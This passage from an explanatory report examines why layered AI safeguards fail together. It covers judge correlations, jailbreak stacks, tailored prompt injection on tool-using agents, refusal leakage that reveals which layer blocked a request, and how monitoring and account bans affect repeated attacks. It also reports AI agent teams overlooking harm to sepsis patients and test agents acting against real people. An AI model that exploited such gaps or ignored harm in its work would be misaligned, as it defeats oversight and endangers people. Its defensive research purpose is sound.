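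For all four judges together, the number of missed actions rises from five to 19 under the strict definition, which doesn't count reviews as catches. The study had no human reviewers, so it can't show how many of the other 14 actions a person would have stopped. Yang found that the choice of definition reversed five conclusions, and that counting reviews as catches favoured GPT-5.5 in all five. Yang recommends reporting both sets of results.

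### Shared weaknesses in alignment training

Layers can also share weaknesses that come from how developers train a model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) compares seven alignment techniques, which are methods of making an AI system's own behaviour safe. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together.

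Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people prefer. One related technique uses feedback from another AI system, and another, weak-to-strong generalisation, has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. In debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the activations linked to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among AI assistants, and developers train a stronger model on the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

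Dung and Mai then considered seven conditions under which these techniques might fail. In the table, "yes" means the condition creates a real chance of failure.

| Condition | RLHF | AI feedback; weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Iterated amplification | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
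| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

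RLHF could fail under five of the conditions, and AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation could fail under the same five. Adding either of them to RLHF therefore removes none of its weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the similar way all three techniques train a model. The three are also among the cheapest techniques to use.

Debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness, so Dung and Mai suggest combining them. But they know of no leading model trained with debate, and it is unclear whether the two techniques would work together.

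Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table are debatable. For example, they mark iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. A shared "yes" doesn't mean that two techniques always fail together. In the earlier example of hard and easy actions, both judges had trouble with the same tenth of the actions, but only half of those got past both. The table is more useful for choosing which combinations to test than for estimating how safe they would be.

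### Two defences with different gaps

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a combination of safeguards with quite different weaknesses. They wanted to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Developers can't rely on input and output filters for such models because users can run them without the filters.

The researchers' first defence was to remove documents related to biological threats from the training data, so that the model never learned their contents. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch this way. Their second defence, circuit breaking, trains an existing model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material.

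Data filtering held up much better against retraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the filtered-out subject, more than ten times as much as earlier defences withstood. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect even when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the model on unrelated text.

The positions reversed when the prompt contained the missing information. Filtered models could use a passage on the subject to answer questions, but models with circuit breaking had trouble doing so. Combining filtering and circuit breaking gave the best protection across the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried one at a time.

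No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining combined with information in the prompt. Retraining probably undid the circuit breaking, and filtering doesn't help once the prompt supplies information the model never learned. Two defences can therefore miss very few of the same single attacks and still both fail when an attacker combines an attack that beats one with an attack that beats the other. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harm may be limited in this case, since someone who can find the information to put in a prompt could also read it without the model.

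O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the filtered models on deliberately false documents about the subject. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the questions they were supposed to fail. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on multiple-choice tests.

### Agents that leave checking to others

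A simple classifier gives the same score whether or not another classifier will check the same text. People, however, may do less about a problem when someone else might deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found similar behaviour in AI agents. They compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents ran on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both targets, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

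With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about one point with Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1.

With Mythos Preview, teams tested the finished program and noticed harm to patients less often than single agents did. When teams noticed harm, they were also less likely to try to fix it. Some agents ignored the problem or treated it as someone else's job. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, and differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of that advantage.

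That figure comes from a statistical comparison, so it doesn't prove that less checking caused the worse results. The AI model that searched the agents' records for these behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to quote evidence for each one.

On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. Teams again took less responsibility for the result, but this consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

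The correlation formula can't predict this effect from tests of each agent alone, because working in a team changes how the agents behave. Adding a veto layer can't make a stack less secure as long as the existing layers stay the same, but if agents or people do the checking, a new reviewer could make the existing ones less careful. The sepsis experiment doesn't test this directly, because the team divided up the work instead of checking the same thing nine times.

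Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a separate reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everyone. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

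## What changes when the attacker adapts to the whole stack

Yang counted shared misses on a fixed list of cases, but an attacker doesn't have to choose from that list. Even if only seven of 560 dangerous actions get past both a rule layer and an AI judge, an adaptive attacker can look for more actions like those seven. A low miss correlation may therefore be of little use in predicting how well the stack resists such an attacker. Yang acknowledges this limit and warns developers not to rely on a stack rated as equivalent to two independent layers to stop an attack aimed at the cases that every layer misses.

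Alotaibi and Ahmed raise the same problem with the older research on software diversity. Its models assume that inputs follow a fixed, though possibly unknown, pattern. An attacker chooses the inputs and can change them after learning what the layers have in common.

The objection is right about what fixed cases can predict. Researchers can still measure shared weaknesses under attack, but they have to specify which kind of sharing they mean.

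### Three measures of shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three easily confused quantities. Goal overlap is the share of harmful goals, such as getting the answer to a dangerous question, that an attacker can achieve against every layer when attacking the layers one at a time. The attacker may use a different prompt for each layer. Prompt overlap is how often layers miss the same prompt. The breach rate is the share of goals that an attacker achieves against the assembled stack.

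Suppose a developer tests filters A and B on 100 harmful goals. For every goal, an attack on A alone finds a prompt that gets past A but not B, and an attack on B alone finds one that gets past B but not A. For 30 of the goals, another prompt would get past both filters, but neither attack finds it because each stops at its first success.

| Measure | Result for the same two filters |
|---|---|
| Goal overlap | 100% |
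| Prompt overlap, on the 200 prompts found | 0% |
| Breach rate, if an attack on the stack finds every prompt that works | 30% |

The developer would think the second filter was useless if they looked at goal overlap, but would think the pair was perfect if they looked at prompt overlap, where the miss correlation is −1.

If both filters only block or allow prompts, the breach rate can't exceed the goal overlap for an attacker who finds every prompt that works, because a prompt that gets past both filters also gets past each one on its own. Real attacks miss some of these prompts, so the measured breach rate can exceed the overlap measured by attacking each filter separately.

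When Anthropic paid people to attack its classifiers and model together, it measured a breach rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on a single set of safeguards, which were much weaker than Anthropic's.

### One strong safeguard and six weak ones

Their tests used 100 harmful behaviours and two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. The strongest of the seven safeguards was a guard model, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters that checks prompts and answers. A likelihood filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable, and a token check looks for unusual tokens. Two probes read the model's activations at different depths. The other two are the instruction that encourages refusal and the vote over altered copies of the prompt.

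Alotaibi and Ahmed ran two kinds of automated attack against each safeguard. A long search tried a median of 720 prompts for each goal. A short search produced its prompts differently and tried 24. They repeated each attack three times, so each attack rate in the table is based on 300 attempts. The results are for Vicuna.

| Safeguard | Success of long search | Success of short search | Benign prompts refused |
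|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token check | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal instruction | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Vote over altered copies | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model cut the long search's success rate from 74% to 3%. The vote reduced it a little, and the other five safeguards made no clear difference. Some of those five work well against other attacks. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts from an older attack that adds odd-looking text, but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the long search. The middle probe caught 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but none of the fluent prompts.

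The guard model did far worse against the short search, letting through 19% of attempts. About 81% failed, which Alotaibi and Ahmed give as a reason the guard is still useful, but about 78% failed with no safeguard at all. A difference that small could be chance. The long search had thirty times as many tries, so search size can't explain why the short one got past the guard more often.

The refusal instruction, by contrast, did nothing against the long search but was the best safeguard against the short one. A developer who had tested only with the long search would have kept the guard and dropped the instruction, which also causes the most false refusals. Using the guard and the instruction together might work better than using either alone against an attacker who can choose between the searches. Testing this would require an attack on the combination, because an attacker who faced both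 could look for prompts that neither search produced.

### Agreement with no safeguard present

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether pairs of safeguards had similar weaknesses by comparing which goals the long search achieved against each one. Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. On their own, these figures would suggest that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

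They then ran the same attack several times on the model with no safeguards. On average, the goals reached in one run correlated at 0.620 with those reached in another. These runs had no safeguards that could share a weakness, so the correlation between two safeguards must exceed 0.620 before it is evidence of a common weakness.

Five pairs were above that average, but none by more than 0.026. That was the excess for the two probes, even though they work in the same way and were trained on the same examples. Comparisons between undefended runs ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so the result for any pair could simply reflect the attack reaching the same goals twice.

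This doesn't mean that the safeguards fail independently, which would give a correlation near zero. Some harmful goals are much easier to reach than others whatever protects the model, as in the earlier example of hard and easy agent actions. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that differences in difficulty account for 71% of the correlation on Vicuna by one method and 83% by another. On Llama-2, the first method gave 34%.

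The researchers had expected to find that the safeguards failed together because they all surround the same model. The results neither confirm this nor rule it out. Testing it would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards fixed.

Prompt overlap was misleading in a different way. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried every safeguard on each of 800 prompts that the searches had produced. The results for the likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1.000 because neither safeguard blocked any prompts, so both sets of results were those of the undefended model. The token check blocked seven of the 800 prompts, the middle probe 30, and the guard model 786.

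Counting blocked prompts can also overstate how much a safeguard helps. With Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so the results with and without the probe had a correlation of 0.965. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend running the same prompts on the undefended model whenever researchers compare safeguards.

### Attacks on the assembled safeguards

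A developer who has tested each safeguard separately might predict that an attack will breach the assembled stack only on the goals where it beat every safeguard individually. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction, the goal overlap, with the stack's breach rate on Vicuna.

| Stack | Predicted breach rate | Breach rate of its best safeguard alone | Measured breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
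| Both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle probe and refusal instruction | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Token check and vote | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| All six without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| All seven | 2% | 3% | 2% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger safeguard alone. The six-layer stack did better than the vote alone, letting through 57% compared with 65%, but the separate tests had predicted 47%. The stack therefore achieved less than half of the expected improvement.

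Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. Chance in the attacks could explain much of it. The long search reaches 74% of goals on the undefended model, and its runs have a correlation of 0.620. By the correlation formula, two such runs would both reach

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67,

or 67% of the goals. A developer who ran the attack twice and kept only the goals reached both times would see a drop of seven points without having added any protection. The predictions for three of the pairs are 65% to 67%, about what two runs against nothing would give. Requiring six separate runs to succeed would lower the prediction further.

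Whichever explanation is right, the separate tests make the stack look safer and less restrictive than it is. The full stack refused 83% of benign prompts, rather than the 60% those tests implied.

Against the long search, the whole stack let through seven of 300 attempts and the guard model alone let through nine, a difference too small to show that the other six safeguards improved security. Adding those six to the guard raised refusals of benign prompts from 26% to 83%.

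The results for Llama-2 show the same pattern where there were enough successful attacks to compare. The long search achieved about 15% of goals with no safeguards. The six-layer stack let through 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3% and with 5.3% for its best safeguard alone. None of 300 attempts got past the seven-layer stack, but that stack also refused every benign prompt, half of which the model already refused without safeguards.

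These figures can't be applied directly to a current commercial system. Both models are small and old, each attack used a single prompt, and each search followed one fixed strategy. An AI grader decided which answers were harmful. One of the researchers relabelled 618 answers, mostly ones the automated graders had found hard to judge, and counted 494 as harmful, compared with the graders' 402. The true success rates may therefore be somewhat higher. Using the researcher's labels lowered the 0.620 to 0.594 and left no pair of safeguards above it.

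The method also becomes less informative as safeguards get stronger, because measuring a correlation requires successful attacks to compare, and strong safeguards allow few of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed regard this as an open problem.

### Good results against existing attacks

Luo and Han (2026) report more favourable results in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, where they tested 15 defences and combinations of them. No single defence was best everywhere, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection and made the model only slightly less useful. For the main comparison, they chose five of 19 existing attacks, mainly for their success against undefended models. The results are therefore good evidence that layers help against people who reuse known methods, but much weaker evidence that they help against someone who designs an attack for a particular stack.

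Their tests also show that Vicuna is an easy target. With up to 80 tries per goal, plain harmful requests eventually worked for 98 of 100 goals on Vicuna and nine on Claude Sonnet 4. A stronger model resists more attacks on its own, so weak filters could look more effective on it than on Vicuna.

### Tailored attacks on agents

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same stacks against both fixed and tailored prompt injection attacks on agents that use tools for tasks such as banking and travel. It covered 13 defences in 66 configurations, with up to four defences at a time. The fixed attacks were the same for every configuration, while the tailored attacks took account of the defences and the order in which they ran.

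| Configuration | Legitimate tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 80.0% | 13.3% | – |
| Two defences | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| Four defences | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

The two-defence stack marks the boundaries of outside text and limits which tools the agent can use. The four-defence stack uses different methods. It marks untrusted text, cleans tool results in two separate steps, and checks proposed actions. Comparing the stacks therefore doesn't show the effect of adding two layers to the same pair.

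The agent with four defences looks slightly safer when judged by fixed attacks alone, but it completed only two of 40 legitimate tasks, so it had few opportunities to do anything harmful. In the fixed attack tests, it never used a tool that could change anything, such as one that sends a message or moves money. In the tailored tests, it either used such a tool or carried out the attack in 39% of runs, compared with 31% for the agent with two defences. Some of those actions may have been legitimate steps in the user's task.

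Chen and colleagues examined the 38 legitimate tasks that the agent failed with the four-defence stack and traced 30 of the failures to interactions between defences. For example, one defence could remove evidence that a later check needed before it would approve an action. Repairing these interactions raised task completion from 5% to 35%, and the fixed attacks still never succeeded. Even then, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did with two defences.

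A stack can block every attack on a benchmark because it blocks nearly everything. Tailored attacks removed the four-defence stack's apparent security advantage, but the stack remained just as restrictive for users.

### What a blocked request reveals

In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that an attack designed for layered systems often defeated a research pipeline that had stopped standard attacks. The researchers work with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and collaborated with the UK AI Security Institute. They recommend hiding which layer blocked a request and keeping the filters in a deployed product separate from publicly available models.

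McKenzie and colleagues' first recommendation is to give all refusals the same format and response time. Layers lose much of their combined strength if the attacker can learn from every failure which one to work on. A combination lock would have the same weakness if it clicked whenever one dial was right. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but a thief who could hear the clicks could set the dials one at a time and would need at most 30 tries.

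Keeping filters separate from public models makes it harder for an attacker to practise in private. Someone who has a copy of the filter can test it as often as they like without the developer noticing. But the best filter in the FAR.AI pipeline was a general-purpose public model with a short set of instructions, which did better than several public models built specifically for filtering. A small company that can't train its own filter may have no better option.

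The FAR.AI results may not carry over exactly to commercial products. The pipeline probably used much smaller models than commercial systems do, and its filters lacked the extensive training that Anthropic gave its classifiers. But McKenzie and colleagues let the pipeline wrongly block 15% of harmless requests, far more than a real service could accept. When the attack's designers couldn't study the target system directly, the attack was less than half as successful, though it still worked about a third of the time.

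Some large providers reveal a lot about their refusals. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, classifier blocks, input validation failures and refusals by the model each come back in a different format, and classifier blocks also name the policy category. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes an option that reports the type of risk, its severity on a four-step scale and whether the filter blocked the content, with separate results for the prompt and the answer.

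Developers need this information to explain a refusal to a user, find the cause of false refusals, or send the request to another model, as Anthropic recommends. An application can hide it from its users, but anyone with direct access to the API can see it.

Removing the labels may not hide which layer blocked a request. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) distinguished a filter's block from a model's refusal using only the system's outward behaviour, with an average score of 98% on a measure that accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications.

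Biometric researchers have studied a similar leak. Maiorana, Hine and Campisi (2015), in *Hill-Climbing Attacks on Multibiometrics Recognition Systems*, examined systems whose matching scores give an attacker feedback, and tested whether reporting coarser scores would help. Withholding the scores altogether still leaves a leak, because even plain accept or reject answers reveal information about a stored template over many attempts, according to Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*

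An AI service can hide why its filter blocked a request, but the attacker still sees that it was blocked. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues found in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated attack could succeed knowing only whether a classifier had flagged each attempt. The attack set off so many flags that they recommend monitoring across requests.

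## Monitors, repeated attempts and response

A filter that checks each request separately does not use the many flags that a persistent attacker sets off. A monitor can count these flags, and the developer can close the account before an attempt succeeds.

### Blocking a request and responding to a pattern

An input filter or output classifier checks a single request, usually before the user has the whole answer. A monitor covers many requests, often after the answers have gone out, and prevents harm only if a person or an automated system acts on its alarms. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) mentions two kinds of action, automated safeguards and human review. For misuse by users, the main responses are to close the account, have a person examine it, or fix the filter that let the request through.

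Anthropic separates intervening in individual answers from monitoring accounts. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to generate spam or malware, the company can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer entirely. It also investigates patterns of violations and can then act against the account. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, likewise lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures.

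A monitor that runs after the event can be more accurate than a filter, because no user is waiting for its result. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes offline classifiers that are more powerful than the ones that block answers in real time, so they can find jailbreaks that the blocking classifiers missed.

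A monitor can't take back an answer the user has already received, so how much it can still prevent depends on how much more help the user needs. Anthropic expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to develop a weapon, so closing the account after the third answer could still stop the project. *Rapid Response* (2024), a study of repairing safeguards from a few examples of a new jailbreak, warns that repair may be inadequate where a single output can directly cause substantial harm.

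Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker when an attacker needs only a little guidance. It is also unsure whether a non-expert could get a useful plan in a short conversation and then carry it out for months without the model. It thinks this is less likely than a long exchange and provisionally left it out of its main analysis. Much of the case for monitoring biological misuse depends on that judgement.

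Sometimes defenders first learn of a failure from the harm it causes. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated posts on social media and uncovered a much broader influence operation. The company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that had promoted a fake think tank as part of the operation. The bans could not remove the published posts, though the campaign seems to have reached few people. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk tests. Before resuming most of its testing, it tightened the agents' internet access and added real-time monitoring, changes that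 protect only against future incidents.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who can keep trying will usually get past a layer that stops 99% of attempts. If each attempt to get a harmful answer has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the chance of at least one success is 63%.

Now suppose that each attempt also carries a separate 9% chance that the developer closes the account. Write s for the chance of success and c for the chance of closure, and count a success even if the account closes immediately afterwards. The chance of succeeding before closure is

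s / (s + c − sc) = 0.01 / 0.0991 ≈ 10%.

The monitor has cut the number of attempts from 100 to an average of about ten, but it hasn't made any single attempt less likely to work.

The 10% depends on several assumptions, and the next table changes them one at a time.

| Situation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 attempts, no closures | 63% |
| One account, 9% chance of closure per attempt | 10% |
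| The same, but the attacker can use ten accounts in turn | 65% |
| One account, but closure takes effect 20 attempts late | 26% |
| One account, but closure takes effect 100 attempts late | 67% |
| One account, but the chance of success rises by one percentage point with each attempt | 40% |

### New accounts

Ten accounts give the attacker about 100 attempts, which is why the result is so close to the one without a monitor. An attacker who keeps going until something works needs about nine replacement accounts on average, so the value of a ban depends mostly on how hard it is to replace the account. If opening a new account takes ten minutes, the bans delay the attacker by an hour and a half. If getting past an identity check takes two days, the delay is nearly 18 days.

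*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much bans slow an attacker down. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer pays a red team to get past the safeguards. The developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their totals, because real bans would interrupt the test and make its results erratic. A different team works out how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

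### When attempts are not independent

Attackers learn from failed attempts. In the table's last row, the attacker starts with a 1% chance of success and gains one percentage point with every attempt, which quadruples the chance of succeeding before closure. Dependence between attempts can also help the developer. If the 1% is an average, and one attacker in a hundred has a method that always works while the others have no working method, then only 1% of attackers will succeed, even if each makes 100 attempts.

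What happens after the first success matters even more. Suppose a project needs two harmful answers, and each attempt has a 1% chance of getting one. Without account closures, 100 attempts would produce at least two successes 26% of the time. With the 9% chance of closure, one account produces two successes less than 1% of the time. On these assumptions, monitoring looks very effective against long projects.

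A universal jailbreak defeats account bans because the attacker can reuse the method from a new account. If the method works 90% of the time after the first success, and the chance of closure stays at 9% per attempt, each account will supply about ten more answers before it closes. A project that needed 40 answers would take about four accounts.

Anthropic's safeguards report has some evidence on which of these pictures is more realistic. In a public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four answered all eight. Those four took 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. After answering seven questions, they still needed at least three more hours for the last one. So a method that had worked before still needed a lot of adjustment, which gives a monitor more failed attempts to detect. Participants also had an automatic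 grader that rated their answers, which a real attacker wouldn't have. However, the challenge used earlier classifiers, and Anthropic warns that the smaller ones it deployed, with a stricter limit on false alarms, could be less robust.

The arithmetic so far assumes that successful and failed attempts are equally likely to get an account closed, which overstates how well the monitor detects successes. A request usually fails because some layer recognised it as harmful, and that layer can also flag it. A successful request got past every layer, and the monitor may miss it too. If successes raised no flags at all, the chance of a first success before closure would still be about 10%, because nearly all the attempts are failures. But an attacker who then had a reliable method could use the account indefinitely. A monitor that relies on the filters' own flags is therefore good at catching attackers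 who are still searching for a method, but poor at catching them once they have one. The offline classifiers in Anthropic's design could catch some of these attackers if they recognise harmful requests that the real-time classifiers miss.

### Slow review and false alarms

The delays in the table are counted in attempts, not hours. A person typing requests by hand might make 20 attempts in an afternoon, while an automated attack could make 100 in a few minutes, long before a reviewer opened the file. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer temporarily suspends an account when suspicious requests accumulate, then warns the user, and bans the account only if the requests continue. A suspension stops the attempts immediately, and a mistaken suspension is easier to correct than a mistaken ban.

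Human review takes a lot of staff time mainly because most alarms are false. The earlier service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. If its monitor flagged 30% of harmful requests and 0.1% of legitimate ones, it would flag about 1,030 requests a day, of which 30 would be harmful. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than 20 people working full time.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) held three workshops for NIST and reviewed 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, and found that scaling up this kind of monitoring is a common worry. Workshop participants asked how human reviewers and AI judges should divide the work as systems grow, and one of the papers expressed doubt that people could keep up with live monitoring at all. NIST's earlier draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), suggests scanning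 with automated methods first and having people check the results. This saves effort, but as with any cascade, the reviewers never see what the scan missed.

If a false alarm closes an account, even a tiny error rate per request is too high. A customer who sends 1,000 requests a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongful closure, has nearly a 10% chance of losing the account within the year.

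Waiting for several flags before closing an account makes wrongful closures much rarer. Suppose the developer uses the same monitor but closes an account only after three flags in a block of 20 requests. An attacker gets about ten attempts on average before the third flag, so the chance of success before closure is still about 10%. For an ordinary customer who makes 1,000 requests a year, the chance of losing the account during that year falls to about 1 in 18,000.

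That figure also assumes that false alarms are independent of one another. A biologist who studies toxins might set off the monitor with 5% of requests instead of 0.1%. The biologist's account would then have a 7.5% chance of being closed in every block of 20 requests, and would almost certainly be closed within a year. So either the developer has to vet these customers and treat them differently, as Anthropic does for some users, or a person has to review the account before it is closed.

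### Repairing the filter

Repairing a filter stops everyone who has the same method, whereas a ban affects only one user. Anthropic's safeguards report says the company can often fix a vulnerability in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers. A more fundamental weakness may need a new kind of defence, which could take weeks or months. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks and allows up to a month for anything harder. If the repair isn't ready by then, the developer restricts access to the model.

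Suppose people use a new jailbreak 50 times a day and a monitor detects 9% of these uses. On average, the first detection will come after about 11 uses, or a little over five hours. The jailbreak will then be used another 50 times if the repair takes one day, or 500 times if it takes ten. A perfect monitor would detect the first use, but this would prevent only about ten uses. Once a monitor is moderately good, a developer gains more from faster repairs than from improving the monitor further.

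Repair can start only if the monitor recognises the jailbreak, so developers look for warnings that don't depend on their own classifiers. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for working jailbreaks and stolen access keys. It also offered rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. The top reward works out to $520 an hour for a method that took 50 hours to find. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that goes further, buying jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

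Anthropic can also use the reward programme to test its monitors. It runs them on the participants' traffic, where it knows that people are trying to get past the safeguards, and can check how many of them the monitors detect. NIST's draft recommends this sort of test. It also recommends that developers decide in advance who is responsible for responding to misuse and consider practising with drills. A monitor's miss rate is much harder to measure in ordinary traffic. One of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed notes that reliable labels for live data are often late, expensive or unavailable. Some workshop participants said that many organisations weren't checking for violations of their terms of service, and another paper in the review found little public information on how developers respond to violations.

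Monitoring a frontier model's own behaviour, rather than the user's, is becoming harder, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Delay and warning, or one strong barrier

OscarD doubts that defence in depth is always wise, but gives a good argument for it. A layer that is unlikely to stop an attack may still delay it, reveal it and use up the attacker's resources. For example, a military outpost can't defeat an invading army, but it can slow the army down and warn the main defences.

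Clymer and colleagues turn delay into an estimate of risk. They start with the chance that a novice who has an unprotected model will succeed after a given amount of work. They then assume that safeguards leave this chance unchanged for a given number of answers but make the answers take longer to obtain:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Here r is the number of requests, Q is how many a novice would make per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) is the time spent getting the r requests past the safeguards. The two p's are the chances of success with and without safeguards.

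Suppose a novice's project needs 60 answers and has a 5% chance of success. At three answers a day, it takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, the chance of success is still 5%, but the project takes 60 days. Fewer people will persist that long, and the developer has 40 more days to notice.

The same model can estimate how long a developer has to react. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. Novices still needed time to finish their projects, so the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, and a one-month response would have been fast enough. They describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs and leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. If the jailbreak let someone do large-scale harm within a few days, a one-month response would be far too slow.

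The case for one strong barrier starts with attackers who aren't deterred by delay, such as a state with a large budget that can buy accounts and wait. In a comment on OscarD's essay, Chris Leong compared weak layers to six children standing in a line to stop a tank. OscarD adds that every extra layer makes the system harder to reason about and gives attackers more interactions to exploit.

Some evidence suggests that developers can make barriers much stronger. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still found a way to bypass every system they tested. Developers may have improved several safeguards at once, so the increase can't be clearly attributed to a single barrier.

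In the repeated-attempt example, strengthening the barrier and closing accounts faster reduce an attacker's chance of success before closure by almost the same amount. Halving the chance of success per attempt, from 1% to 0.5%, lowers it from 10% to 5.3%, as does doubling the chance of closure per attempt, from 9% to 18%. The stronger barrier is the better choice if accounts are cheap, because it doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs, while faster closure only makes them open accounts more often. It is also better when one answer is enough to do harm.

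Once an attacker has a reliable way through the barrier, improving the monitor helps more than strengthening the barrier. If the attacker's method works 90% of the time, raising the chance of account closure to 18% cuts the number of answers they get from each account from ten to five, provided the monitor can recognise the successful requests. Strengthening the barrier beforehand may have delayed the discovery of the method, but it does not reduce the number of answers per account once the method is known.

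A stricter barrier also disrupts legitimate users more than a monitor that acts only on patterns. SecurityBrief UK reported that many of the actions Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block are part of routine professional security testing. For harmful projects that take months, a good monitor is probably a better use of effort than a slightly stricter classifier. But when a single answer is enough to cause harm, the monitor's warning comes too late for the first victim, and the developer has to rely on safeguards that act before the user receives the answer.

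## Designing and testing for the loss of one layer

Safeguards that must stop harm before the user receives an answer must still work after an attacker defeats one of them. A developer can test this before release, and biometric engineers have a method for doing so that requires no forgeries.

### Simulating a forged trait

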